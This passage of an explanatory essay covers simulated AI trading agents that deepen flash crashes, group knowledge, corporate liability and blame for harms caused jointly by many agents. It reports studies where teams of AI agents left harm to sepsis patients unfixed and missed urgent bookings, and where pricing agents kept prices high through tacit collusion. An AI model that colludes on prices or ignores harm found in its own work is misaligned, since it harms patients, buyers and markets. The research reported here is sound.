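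Hundreds of agents, each with 300 shares, traded in this market, buying and selling as often as the real models had. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, and if it sold, it sold everything at once. The table gives the average deepest fall.

| | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 Gemini agents | 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sale | 2.6% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| 2010-sized crash | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

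Nobody attacked the market or tampered with the agents in these runs. The DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the larger crash just by selling when prices fell and they were losing money. Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%, and the DeepSeek agents turned the smaller sale into one in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% of runs with 300. As in the model with g, a modest increase in the number of agents made a large difference. The Luna agents did not react to prices, so they added nothing to the falls.

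Luna is not safe under all instructions. Wang and Saxena also used a sentence in the instructions to give each agent one of five investor personalities, including a momentum trader, who follows recent price movements. With that mixture, 400 Luna agents deepened the larger crash to 12.7% and turned the smaller sale into a flash crash in every run.

When 400 DeepSeek agents made a decision every minute instead of every four minutes, they did more damage. The larger crash reached 35.9% because they sold before the value traders had time to absorb the earlier sales.

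### Halts and limits outside the model

Two simple controls removed most or all of the agents' effect. One froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. The other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. Either one brought the larger crash back to 9.2%. With the smaller sale, the freeze brought the fall back to the original 2.6%, and the loss limit brought it to 3.3% with DeepSeek or Gemini agents. Much like the price ceiling suggested for the book about flies, both controls work without querying the language model, because they need only the price and the agent's own position.

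Some limits can make a crash worse, though. Many investors use stop orders, which sell their shares once they reach a certain loss. When the simulated agents had stop orders at 3%, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first forced sales pushed other agents past their limits, and those agents' sales pushed more agents past theirs. So a rule that protects one investor can raise g for everyone. Wang and Saxena recommend that an agent that reaches its limit should stop trading and keep its shares.

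The pause that American exchanges now apply to large stocks was less effective than the freeze. It keeps the price within 5% of its average over the last five minutes and stops trading if the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds. With this pause, 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the larger crash to 12.9%. But the freeze also interrupted calm markets, on average 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents.

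Conventional trading firms must already use controls like these. The American rule that Knight broke requires brokers to block orders beyond preset limits, and European rules require firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Wang and Saxena found no such protection in published designs for language-model traders. Of the seven designs with public code, none enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model.

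Their simulation has several weaknesses. The agents' behavior in each market situation comes from only nine answers. When the researchers drew new samples from those answers, the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents turned the smaller sale into a flash crash varied from 40% to 100%. The simulated market is also thin, since selling about $12 million of shares in ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. With twice as many value traders, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the smaller fall only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

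Other simplifications could make the simulated crashes too large or too small. Real agents might sell in several steps, and when the simulated agents divided each sale into four orders, the larger crash reached 11.2% instead of 17.3%. But the simulated value traders never get scared out of buying, while many buyers in 2010 did. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to any real market. The finding that the agents make a large crash worse is more reliable, because DeepSeek agents added at least 3.5 percentage points to the larger crash in all 15 versions of the market that Wang and Saxena tried.

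### Agents that react alike

Herding usually means copying, as when an investor buys because others are buying. Language models may do less of this than people. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the models' trading strategies varied less than people's and relied more on a share's underlying value, and the large price bubbles that human traders create did not appear. These results are more reassuring about bubbles than about crashes. Agents that run the same model can all sell in response to the same price chart without copying each other. A market also needs traders who disagree with the sellers, so traders who vary less can make it more fragile even if each of them is more sensible.

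Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten forecasting models were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If the errors of every pair of forecasters were equally correlated, the effective number of independent forecasters would be given by a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of forecasters and r is the correlation. With ten forecasters and a result of 1.4, r is about 0.68. An owner who found that ten such models agreed would have learned little more than from asking one.

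Using models from different companies helps somewhat. When Wang and Saxena mixed their three models equally, 400 agents deepened the larger crash to 12.8% instead of 17.3%, because a third of them were Luna agents that didn't sell on price alone. But the models behaved much more alike when they received bad news. If the description included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time. Agents can sell too much even if the news is true. When the share's real value dropped by 8% in the simulation, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value.

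Financial authorities have begun to study these effects. In April 2026 the Bank of England told members of parliament that it was testing how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding, and denied taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). In June it joined the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, in a project that uses language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare these agents with simple rule-based ones and look for what makes their behavior correlated (BIS's *Project Logos* (2026)).

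Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that month that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. But she warned that this could change quickly and that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, "especially if their objectives drift from original goals", a drift she linked to misalignment (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*). The simulated DeepSeek agents made a crash worse without any such drift. Breeden suggested that markets might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the possibility of building public policy aims into the agents' objectives.

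In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents, according to Wang and Saxena. By September, the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade. Most of these accounts presumably hold different shares, but their owners can't see how many others use the same model with similar instructions.

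### What a trader in a cascade knows

The traders in these cases had different kinds of information about the market, and none had enough to recognize a cascade.

| What the agent might know | The fund's sell program in 2010 | A fast trader's program in 2010 | DeepSeek agent in Wang and Saxena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own act | How much it had sold | Its trades and the contracts it held | Its shares, and whether they had lost money |
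| The joint outcome | The last minute's trading volume | Prices, trades and nearby orders, but not who placed them | Recent prices, but nothing about other agents |
| That the outcome is harmful | Nothing | At most its own losses | Its own losses, and general information about crashes from its training |
| That the developer does not want it | Nothing in its rule | Unknown, because the code is secret | Only a limit on how many shares it could hold |

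The DeepSeek agent can see that the price has fallen, but not whether the company is worth less or other agents are selling because of the previous fall. Selling may be sensible if the company is worth less, but it is a mistake if agents are only reacting to each other, because the price will soon return to $100. To tell the difference, the agent would need to know what the share is worth or how many other agents are selling for the same reason.

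A capable language model was almost certainly trained on accounts of the 2010 crash and could explain how it happened, but it may still fail to recognize the next one. In one of Wang and Saxena's tests, Gemini was shown a false news report that had caused a brief market fall in 2013. With the original wording, it sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 incident or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced President Obama's name with his title, Gemini sold in 96%. It had information about the 2013 incident but did not apply it to an almost identical one.

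An agent that recognized a cascade might still sell, because it would be in the same position as the herders on the shared pasture. If the price is going to fall for several more minutes, selling before everyone else may be the best way to limit its own losses. An agent that worked out that g was close to 1 could therefore sell sooner than one that hadn't.

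## Whether a group of agents can know what no member knows

No single trading program in a flash crash has enough information to recognize the cascade, but the programs together may have enough. In the small model of a crash, a trader who tested her own program would find that it barely moves the price, but anyone who collected all the traders' results could work out how far a piece of bad news would lower the price. Whether the traders as a group knew this depends on what it means for a group to know something, and computer scientists, philosophers and judges have given different answers.

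### Pooling what the members know

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) studies networks of computers in which each machine has only its own records and the messages it has received. It defines several ways for such a group to know a fact, the weakest of which is distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know that fact.

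Formally, a member knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation that fits the member's information. The group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation that fits all the members' information combined.

Suppose one agent handles orders for a fund and knows that the fund is selling a large block of shares. Another agent works for a broker and knows that many clients have stop orders just below the current price, so a sale of that size would force those clients to sell too. Forced sales follow only if both facts hold.

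| Situation | Fits what the fund's agent knows | Fits what the broker's agent knows | Forced sales follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund selling, stop orders close | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fund selling, stop orders far away | Yes | No | No |
| Fund not selling, stop orders close | No | Yes | No |
| Fund not selling, stop orders far away | No | No | No |

The fund's agent can't rule out the second situation and the broker's agent can't rule out the third, so neither knows that forced sales are coming. Their combined knowledge rules out every situation except the first, in which forced sales follow. The pair therefore has distributed knowledge of the forced sales.

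This result depends on which situations are on the list. If a large buyer unknown to both agents might absorb the sale, their combined information also fits a situation in which no forced sales follow. The pair then no longer has distributed knowledge of the forced sales. Pooling also can't supply a fact that doesn't follow from the members' combined information. For example, two Q-tables jointly determine the price that a pair of sellers will charge, but neither table represents buyers, so the combined tables don't either.

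If the fund's agent mentions its order to the broker's agent, the broker's agent can work out that forced sales are coming. If it then tells the fund's agent, both agents know. The fact may still not be common knowledge, which also requires each agent to know that the other knows, to know that the other knows that it knows, and so on without end.

Common knowledge matters when agents have to act together. Suppose the fund's agent and the broker's agent would each stop selling only if certain that the other would stop too. The fund's agent proposes this over a connection that sometimes loses messages. It can't rely on the plan until it gets a reply, the broker's agent can't be sure its reply arrived until it gets a confirmation, and the confirmation might also be lost. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages over such a connection is enough to make the plan common knowledge.

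Distributed knowledge requires no messages between members. Halpern and Moses give the example of a deadlock, in which programs block each other. One program might have a file open and be waiting for the printer, while another has the printer and is waiting for the file. Each program records what it is waiting for, but neither has the information that they are waiting for each other. A detection program can collect the records and find the deadlock. Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for this step from distributed knowledge to knowledge that some member has.

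### Information that nobody has worked out

The detection program has to combine the agents' information and draw inferences from it, but the definition of distributed knowledge ignores both steps. A group can have distributed knowledge even if its members never communicate and nobody puts their information together. The definition also assumes perfect inference. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that it credits a processor with knowledge that the processor may not be "aware" of and has done no calculation to obtain. By this standard, a computer that stores the product of two large prime numbers knows both primes, even if it would need centuries to find them.

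Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, uses an example to show that a person can have information without knowing what follows from it. Someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to say whether that makes five dollars, but most people don't know until they add the amounts and get $4.94.

This is a good reason not to treat distributed knowledge as knowledge in the everyday sense, but the concept is useful for showing what a group can't do. If the agents' pooled information doesn't settle whether a harm is coming, they can't find out by exchanging messages and would need new information from outside. If it does settle the matter, the conclusion could still be easy or hard to reach. The DeepMind paper's definition of misalignment leaves the same question open by referring to what a system could predict "in principle".

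### When one agent's information is no clue at all

In the fund example, each agent has at least some evidence of the forced sales. If the four situations are equally likely, the chance of forced sales is 25%. Either agent's information alone raises it to 50%, and both together raise it to 100%.

Sometimes one agent's information doesn't help predict an outcome unless it is combined with another's. Suppose two delivery agents each toss a coin to choose between two loading bays, numbered 0 and 1, and their trucks block each other if they choose the same bay. The deliveries go through only if the two numbers differ, a relation that computer scientists call exclusive-or. An auditor who examines just one agent, however thoroughly, still has to put the chance of a blockage at 50%, the same as before. An auditor who sees both choices knows whether the trucks will block each other. In information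 theory, each choice alone provides zero bits of information about the outcome, and the two together provide one bit, which is enough to determine it. Information that several sources provide only jointly is called synergy.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses, didn't know the size of the group, and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents react in the same way, the total can keep jumping past the target. With a target of 500, for example, the total drops from 600 to 400 if every agent lowers its guess from 60 to 40. The group does better if some agents adjust their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

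One of Riedl's tests measured how well two agents' current guesses jointly predicted their next ones, beyond what either agent's guess predicted alone. Another did something similar for the whole group's error. Riedl found synergy across the 600 groups with both tests, but the evidence is much weaker for any particular group. In the test of the group's error, the result was highly significant when Riedl combined the groups, but only about 3.5% of them individually passed the usual 5% significance threshold, which is no more than chance would produce.

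Some groups received plain instructions. In a second set, each agent had a persona, and in a third, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what other agents might do. The combined guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's later error only in the third set, and even there the third agent added almost nothing to the best pair. These groups didn't find the target significantly more often than the others. Synergy was associated with success only when the agents also shared enough information to coordinate.

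Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, because it also arises in systems as simple as two coin tosses. The study used only one game, which closely resembles the exclusive-or case, so synergy may be harder to find elsewhere. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) nevertheless recommends this kind of analysis for anyone who describes a group of agents as more than the sum of its parts.

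### Groups with beliefs of their own

A stronger claim is that some groups are agents themselves. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit for the view that a group agent may have representations and motivations distinct from those of its members. On List and Pettit's account, an agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its representations to pursue them. A group can do this only if it has a way to combine its members' contributions into a single, reasonably consistent view that guides its actions.

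A group that decides every question by majority vote can end up with inconsistent views. Suppose three agents manage a fund together and agree that a crash is coming only if a big seller is active, stop orders are close to the current price, and buyers are scarce.

| | Big seller active? | Stop orders close? | Buyers scarce? | Crash coming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
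| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the three conditions, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The group can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the conditions and deriving the conclusion. It would then believe that a crash is coming, and might stop trading, although every member believes the opposite.

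That belief isn't necessarily knowledge, because the majority may be wrong about one of the conditions. But unlike with distributed knowledge, the group has drawn the conclusion and can act on it.

Firms have many such procedures, including keeping records, holding meetings and giving managers the authority to decide. A team of AI agents may qualify too if a coordinating agent collects the results and directs the others. Strangers in a market usually don't qualify. *Distributional AGI Safety* distinguishes group agents such as corporations from markets, where people act on their own incentives and price signals combine their decisions. A falling share price carries information from thousands of traders, but the traders have no common goal and no procedure for deciding how to respond.

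A network of agents can also have abilities that no member has. In the paper's example, one agent produces a financial report by asking a second to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyze the trends, and then combining their work. The paper suggests that general intelligence could first appear in a network like this, where people might not recognize it immediately. It therefore recommends tracking the tasks that groups of agents routinely solve but no member could solve alone.

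Such an ability is easier to detect than distributed knowledge because it shows in the finished work, but it doesn't ensure that important information reaches the agent that needs it. Suppose the third agent reads that the company is about to break the terms of a loan, but the first agent asked only for revenue and profit. The report may then leave this out, even though every agent did what it was asked.

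### A bank and its employees

Courts have faced the same problem with companies. Under the ordinary American rule, to prove that a company knowingly committed a crime, prosecutors must show that at least one employee had the guilty knowledge. A company that divides its work finely enough might have no such employee.

The best-known departure from this rule is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a ruling by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

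The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew at work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this instruction allowed the jury to convict it merely for negligently maintaining poor internal communications. The First Circuit upheld the conviction and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a company that, like other large corporations, divides knowledge among its employees.

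The facts make the case a poor test of pooled knowledge. According to the opinion, a single teller handled each withdrawal, although Diamantis and some other commentators describe several tellers who each handled part of the money. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately failed to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that the ruling seems to rest on the head teller's state of mind. However, the jury's reasoning is unclear, because it had found her not guilty of helping the bank to break the law.

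Nyquist and colleagues, lawyers at a corporate law firm, explain that courts have sometimes pooled employees' knowledge to show that a company knew a fact, but have generally refused to infer criminal intent by combining what several innocent employees knew. In their example, one employee certifies to the government that the company has no conflict of interest, while another knows of a conflict but not of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee has lied. In 2010 another federal appeals court rejected pooled knowledge in civil fraud cases, calling it "loose constructive knowledge". A senior Justice Department official said in December 2025 that the department did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered among their staff.

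Diamantis makes a more basic criticism, using a hypothetical case in which two tellers at different branches each pay $5,500 to the same customer and a third employee knows the $10,000 rule. Adding up what they know gives the bank three facts, but the bank doesn't know it has to file a report until someone connects the two payments, adds them and compares the total with the limit. Diamantis argues that the First Circuit in effect credited the bank with every conclusion that followed from its employees' knowledge, a standard that no person or company could meet.

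The standard Diamantis rejects is essentially distributed knowledge as Halpern and Moses define it. That definition is reasonable for working out what a network of computers could achieve, but much harsher as a test of guilt. He would instead consider how much it would cost a company to manage the information and whether similar companies would have drawn the conclusion.

According to Elliott's *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, showing that different parts of a company held the relevant pieces of information doesn't prove that the company had a guilty mind, but it can prove that the company had the information it needed to obey the law. Elliott would then examine whether management had built a system that could use that information. An employee's isolated lapse wouldn't count against a company whose system normally worked.

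### Teams that fail to use what they have

With AI agents, researchers can run the same task many times and check the logs to see what each agent had read before it acted. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran the same Claude model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both with the data provided, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than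 for programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with the two other models.

All nine agents shared a workspace and could run the code in it. Halpern and Moses note that distributed knowledge and common knowledge are the same if every processor's knowledge comes from a common memory. By that standard, every agent knew whatever followed from the shared files, including much about which patients the program would miss. In practice, an agent had to run the finished program on patient data to find out, and the Mythos Preview teams did this less often than single agents. The teams also discovered harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they discovered. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

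Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap falls to about 17 points after accounting for whether any agent tested the program and discovered harm, and to 4 points after also accounting for whether any agent tried to fix it. Failure to try to fix the harm therefore seems to explain more of the gap than failure to discover it. However, the AI model that labeled these behaviors had information on how each program performed, which may have influenced its labels. In a second task, a news recommender, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

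More communication, whether through a group chat or agents reviewing each other's work, did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, who was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tracked more closely how information moved through teams where each agent served a different person. In one test, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and their agents had to find them appointments before a deadline by moving routine ones. In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a patient's case urgent arrived over two to five calls. In those scenarios, teams running Claude Opus 5 succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 85% for a single agent that handled every call.

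Missing information explains only part of this difference. For 80% of the patients whom these teams failed to book in time, some agent had all the facts by the end, though a few of those facts may have come too late to help. For 57% of the missed patients, the agent acting for the patient had all the facts when it last took an action. Opus 5's agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's teams lacked information more often, and for more than half of the patients they missed, no agent ever had all the facts.

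Here too, more communication could make things worse. In the runs that can be compared, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81% of cases when they could share only patient notes and the calendar, and in 70% when they could also message each other. Better instructions helped. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent.

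In another test, groups of users ordered food or booked trips together through their agents, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed orders, the agent that placed the order had the request from the start or had been sent it by another agent. But by the time it paid, the request had entered its context, the text the model works from, in only 47% to 67% of completed orders. In the rest, the agent paid before reading its messages.

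Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with different fixes. Giving one agent sole authority to pay made almost no difference. Opus 5's teams honored the request in 47% of reruns, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. When the software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, the figure rose to 73%. Unlike the clinic agents, which often failed to act on facts they already had, these agents had the power to act but hadn't read their messages.

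### Where the information is and what can use it

Whether information exists somewhere in a group is a separate question from whether anything in the group can act on it. An investigator can answer the first by pooling the members' records and checking what follows from them. To answer the second, she has to find an agent, procedure or piece of software that receives the right records, can draw the conclusion in time, and has the power to change what the group does.

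An operator who runs a whole team can add such a part, as the safety lead and the block on payments show. But pricing agents at competing shops could pool what they know only by sharing information with a rival, which might make it easier to keep prices high.

Even when traders are strangers to one another, their market can contain a mechanism that pools information and acts on it. The safeguard that paused trading on 6 May 2010 took account of many traders' stop orders at once, which no individual trader could have done. It didn't need complete information about the cascade to interrupt it.

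## Who should have known when no agent did

Even if no agent had the information to recognize a harm, somebody may be at fault for not having it. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug, believing it is safe, and a patient with a heart condition dies. The drug's literature warned of this risk, but the doctor was too lazy to read it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) discusses a case like this in its mathematical account of blame.

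### A formula for blame

In this account, blame for a harm depends on how far the agent believed it could change the chance of the harm, and on what the change would have cost. For any one alternative to what the agent did:

blame = (chance of harm with the action taken − chance of harm with the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Both chances are the agent's own estimates before it acts. The first factor is zero if the alternative would not have made the harm less likely, and the extra cost is zero if the alternative was no more costly. Cost includes effort, time and danger. Whoever judges the case chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less a high cost excuses the agent. The agent's overall blame is the highest result for any alternative and lies between 0 and 1.

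Suppose bordeebook's owner had thought there was a 30% chance that the price of the book about flies would rise out of control, and no chance if he set a ceiling. With N at 100 and a cost of 2 for setting the ceiling, his blame for not setting one is 0.3 × 0.98, or about 0.29. If the only remedy had cost 95, his blame would be 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015. A high cost is also why we don't usually blame someone for refusing to give up his own life to save another person.

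If the owner had never imagined a price spiral, he would have put both chances at zero, and the formula would assign him no blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow the judge to replace the agent's beliefs with those it should have had. For the careless doctor, these are the beliefs she would have held after reading the warning.

### A lake with a hundred fishermen

The formula gives strange results when many agents cause a harm together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen who live by a lake, where all the fish will die out if at least 10 of the fishermen overfish. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least 10 others will overfish. If they do, holding back won't save the fish, so he overfishes too, and by the end of the year the fish are gone.

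One fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine others overfish. Even if he thinks each of the other 99 has just a one in five chance of overfishing, the chance of exactly nine is about 0.0017, which is the most blame he can have before any allowance for cost. If all 100 fishermen hold the same belief, their blame adds up to only 0.17, although together they emptied the lake and could easily have spared it. Replacing their beliefs with more reasonable ones doesn't help, because each fisherman correctly predicted what the others would do.

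Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the blame of the group first. They compare the chance of the harm as things stood with the chance if the group had coordinated, for example by agreeing on fines for overfishing. The cost now includes the cost of organizing this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that coordination would have cut the chance of ruin from 0.99 to 0.05 at an extra cost of 20, with N at 100:

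group blame = (0.99 − 0.05) × (100 − 20) / 100 = 0.94 × 0.8 = 0.752

If the fishermen had no common language and coordination would have cost 95, the group's blame would fall to 0.047.

Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Members are added to the group one at a time, and each member's share is the amount by which its arrival raises the group's blame, averaged over every possible order. When all the fishermen are alike, each gets 0.752 / 100, or about 0.0075. The shares are still tiny, but they now add up to the whole group's blame.

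Some philosophers would reject dividing a group's blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper's comparison with a stew, whose flavor comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient is responsible for a particular fraction of it. A group may likewise be to blame for its actions without any member bearing a fixed share of the blame.

### Whose beliefs count

The group calculation depends on somebody's estimate of the chance of ruin. Friedenberg and Halpern admit that it is "certainly not clear" what a group's epistemic state (its beliefs about what might happen) should be. Pooling everything the fishermen know would bring back the problem with distributed knowledge, since they would be blamed for conclusions that nobody had drawn. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest using either one member's beliefs or society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe.

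The choice can change the result a good deal. In another of their examples, a committee of seven rejects a bill that everyone agrees should pass, because five members vote no. One of the five thought each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and her share of the blame is 0.073. Another had the same options at the same costs but put the chance at 40%. Her share is 0.125, because she had more reason to think the bill needed help. If each member's own beliefs count, an optimist can get less blame than a colleague whose estimate was more accurate.

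Judging an agent by what a reasonable agent would have believed removes this advantage, but the standard is hard to apply to simple software. The doctor could have read the warning, but a Q-learner can't read anything or form a belief about buyers, so it makes little sense to ask what it should have believed. The standard fits a language model somewhat better, since the model has general information about collusion and crashes that it could have applied. With both kinds of agent, there are people who could have found out more.

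### People who can see more than the agents

| Who | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the agent behaves in simulations, including against copies of itself | Training and built-in limits |
| Firm that deploys the agent | Its own prices, costs and sales before and after | Instructions, limits and whether to keep using it |
| Market operator | Prices or orders from every participant | Rules and pauses that apply to everyone |
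| Regulator | Records that it can demand from several firms | Legal requirements and penalties |

A firm that deploys a pricing agent can often do more on its own to prevent the harm than a fisherman can. If the owner of one download shop fixed its price at $4, the other shop would earn most by charging $4 too. The owner could therefore bring the whole market back to the competitive price alone, giving up $4 a day in profit, but he may not know that $6 is too high. A trader in a falling market, like a fisherman, can do little alone. In the small model of a crash, where 80 programs sell when the price falls, removing one program reduces the fall from 5% to about 4.8%.

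The Shapley value gives a larger share of the blame to anyone who could prevent the harm alone. In an invented example, an exchange could stop a crash at low cost by pausing trading, so its blame alone would be 0.7. Two traders could also stop the crash, but only together and at a high cost, so the pair's blame would be 0.3 and either trader's alone would be zero. The three together would also have a blame of 0.7. They can join the group in six orders. The exchange raises the group's blame by 0.7 in four of them, and by 0.4 in the two where it joins last. Its share is the average of these increases, 0.6, and each trader's share is 0.05. A market operator can therefore bear most of the blame for a crash in which it made no trades.

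Existing law can hold people responsible for what they failed to check. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) identifies two main grounds under American law: negligent selection, which means choosing an agent without reasonable care, and negligent supervision, which means failing to monitor it properly. A platform on which many agents operate could also be liable, depending on how much control it has over them. None of this liability depends on the software having known anything, and the SEC's fine against Knight Capital didn't either.

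Courts are unlikely to calculate Shapley values. Gabison and Xian explain that judges dislike dividing liability by each party's contribution because the contributions are hard to estimate. When judges can't separate the causes of a harm, they may impose joint and several liability, under which the victim can recover the full amount from any one of the parties. That party must then try to recover some of the money from the others. This protects victims, but a small firm whose agent played a minor part could have to pay the full amount.

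### Do published experiments count as a warning?

Whether a developer or firm should have known about a harm depends largely on whether it could have foreseen it. Economists published the experiments on Q-learning agents in 2020 and began publishing those on language models in 2024, so a company that deploys such an agent in late 2026 can hardly claim that nobody had thought it might keep prices high.

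*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* takes this argument furthest. It recommends presuming that pricing agents of this kind will collude unless firms show otherwise by testing the agents in representative markets before using them. Neither a firm's instructions nor an agent's written reasoning need reveal any intention to collude, so the paper treats tests of behavior as the only useful evidence.

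One objection is that a firm can't learn from a general warning whether its own agent is keeping prices high, since the experiments' results depended on the model, what it could see and which agents it faced. A firm that tested its agent without the rival's might therefore learn little. The certification paper also concedes that nobody can directly measure how far collusion has raised profits in a real market, because nobody knows exactly how demand there responds to price.

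The formula for blame can account for both the warning and this objection. Suppose a reasonable reader of the experiments would put the chance of overpricing at 30%, and monthly checks on the firm's profit margins would reduce it to 10%. At a cost of 5, with N at 100, the blame for not checking is 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.19. If the firm does check and finds that its margins have risen sharply although nothing else has changed, it might then put the chance at 80%. If it could still reduce this to 10% at the same cost, its blame for doing nothing would be 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67. A general warning may therefore be a weak reason to condemn a firm for the harm but a good reason to expect it to check its margins. The doctor's case is similar, since the literature described which patients were at risk, but she still had to find out whether hers was one of them.

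Others object that certification would hold software to a stricter standard than people, since executives may lawfully watch a competitor's prices and follow them. The certification paper replies that the law tolerates this only because people find tacit collusion hard to sustain and courts find it hard to verify. But people do sometimes manage it, as in the paper's own example of a gas station that silently copies the prices of the one across the street. The case for treating software differently is stronger if software makes such coordination much more common, and the German petrol stations are still the best evidence outside a simulation that it does.

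### American law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, applies only if sellers have agreed in some way. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit describes such an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Sellers who only raise prices in parallel don't break this law. A customer who sues without direct evidence of an agreement must also point to "plus factors" that suggest one, such as a seller acting against its own interests.

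Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, so it doesn't apply to two shops whose owners independently install Q-learning agents, however high their prices go. Those prices may still harm buyers as much as a secret cartel would.

Most of the cases that have reached American courts are about sellers who use the same software. Kully and Kadoura (2026), in *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*, find an emerging consensus that such a case can go ahead if it alleges that the sellers gave the software company confidential data, which the company pooled to recommend prices to all of them. In a 2023 ruling on RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, the judge found that the strongest evidence of an agreement was that each owner supplied its data "knowing that RealPage would require the same from its horizontal competitors". The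 judge relied on what the owners knew about one another and didn't need to decide what the software knew.

Guests of casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over the same pricing software, made by Cendyn, and got opposite results. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the court ruled that competitors don't break the law merely by each adopting similar pricing tools. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

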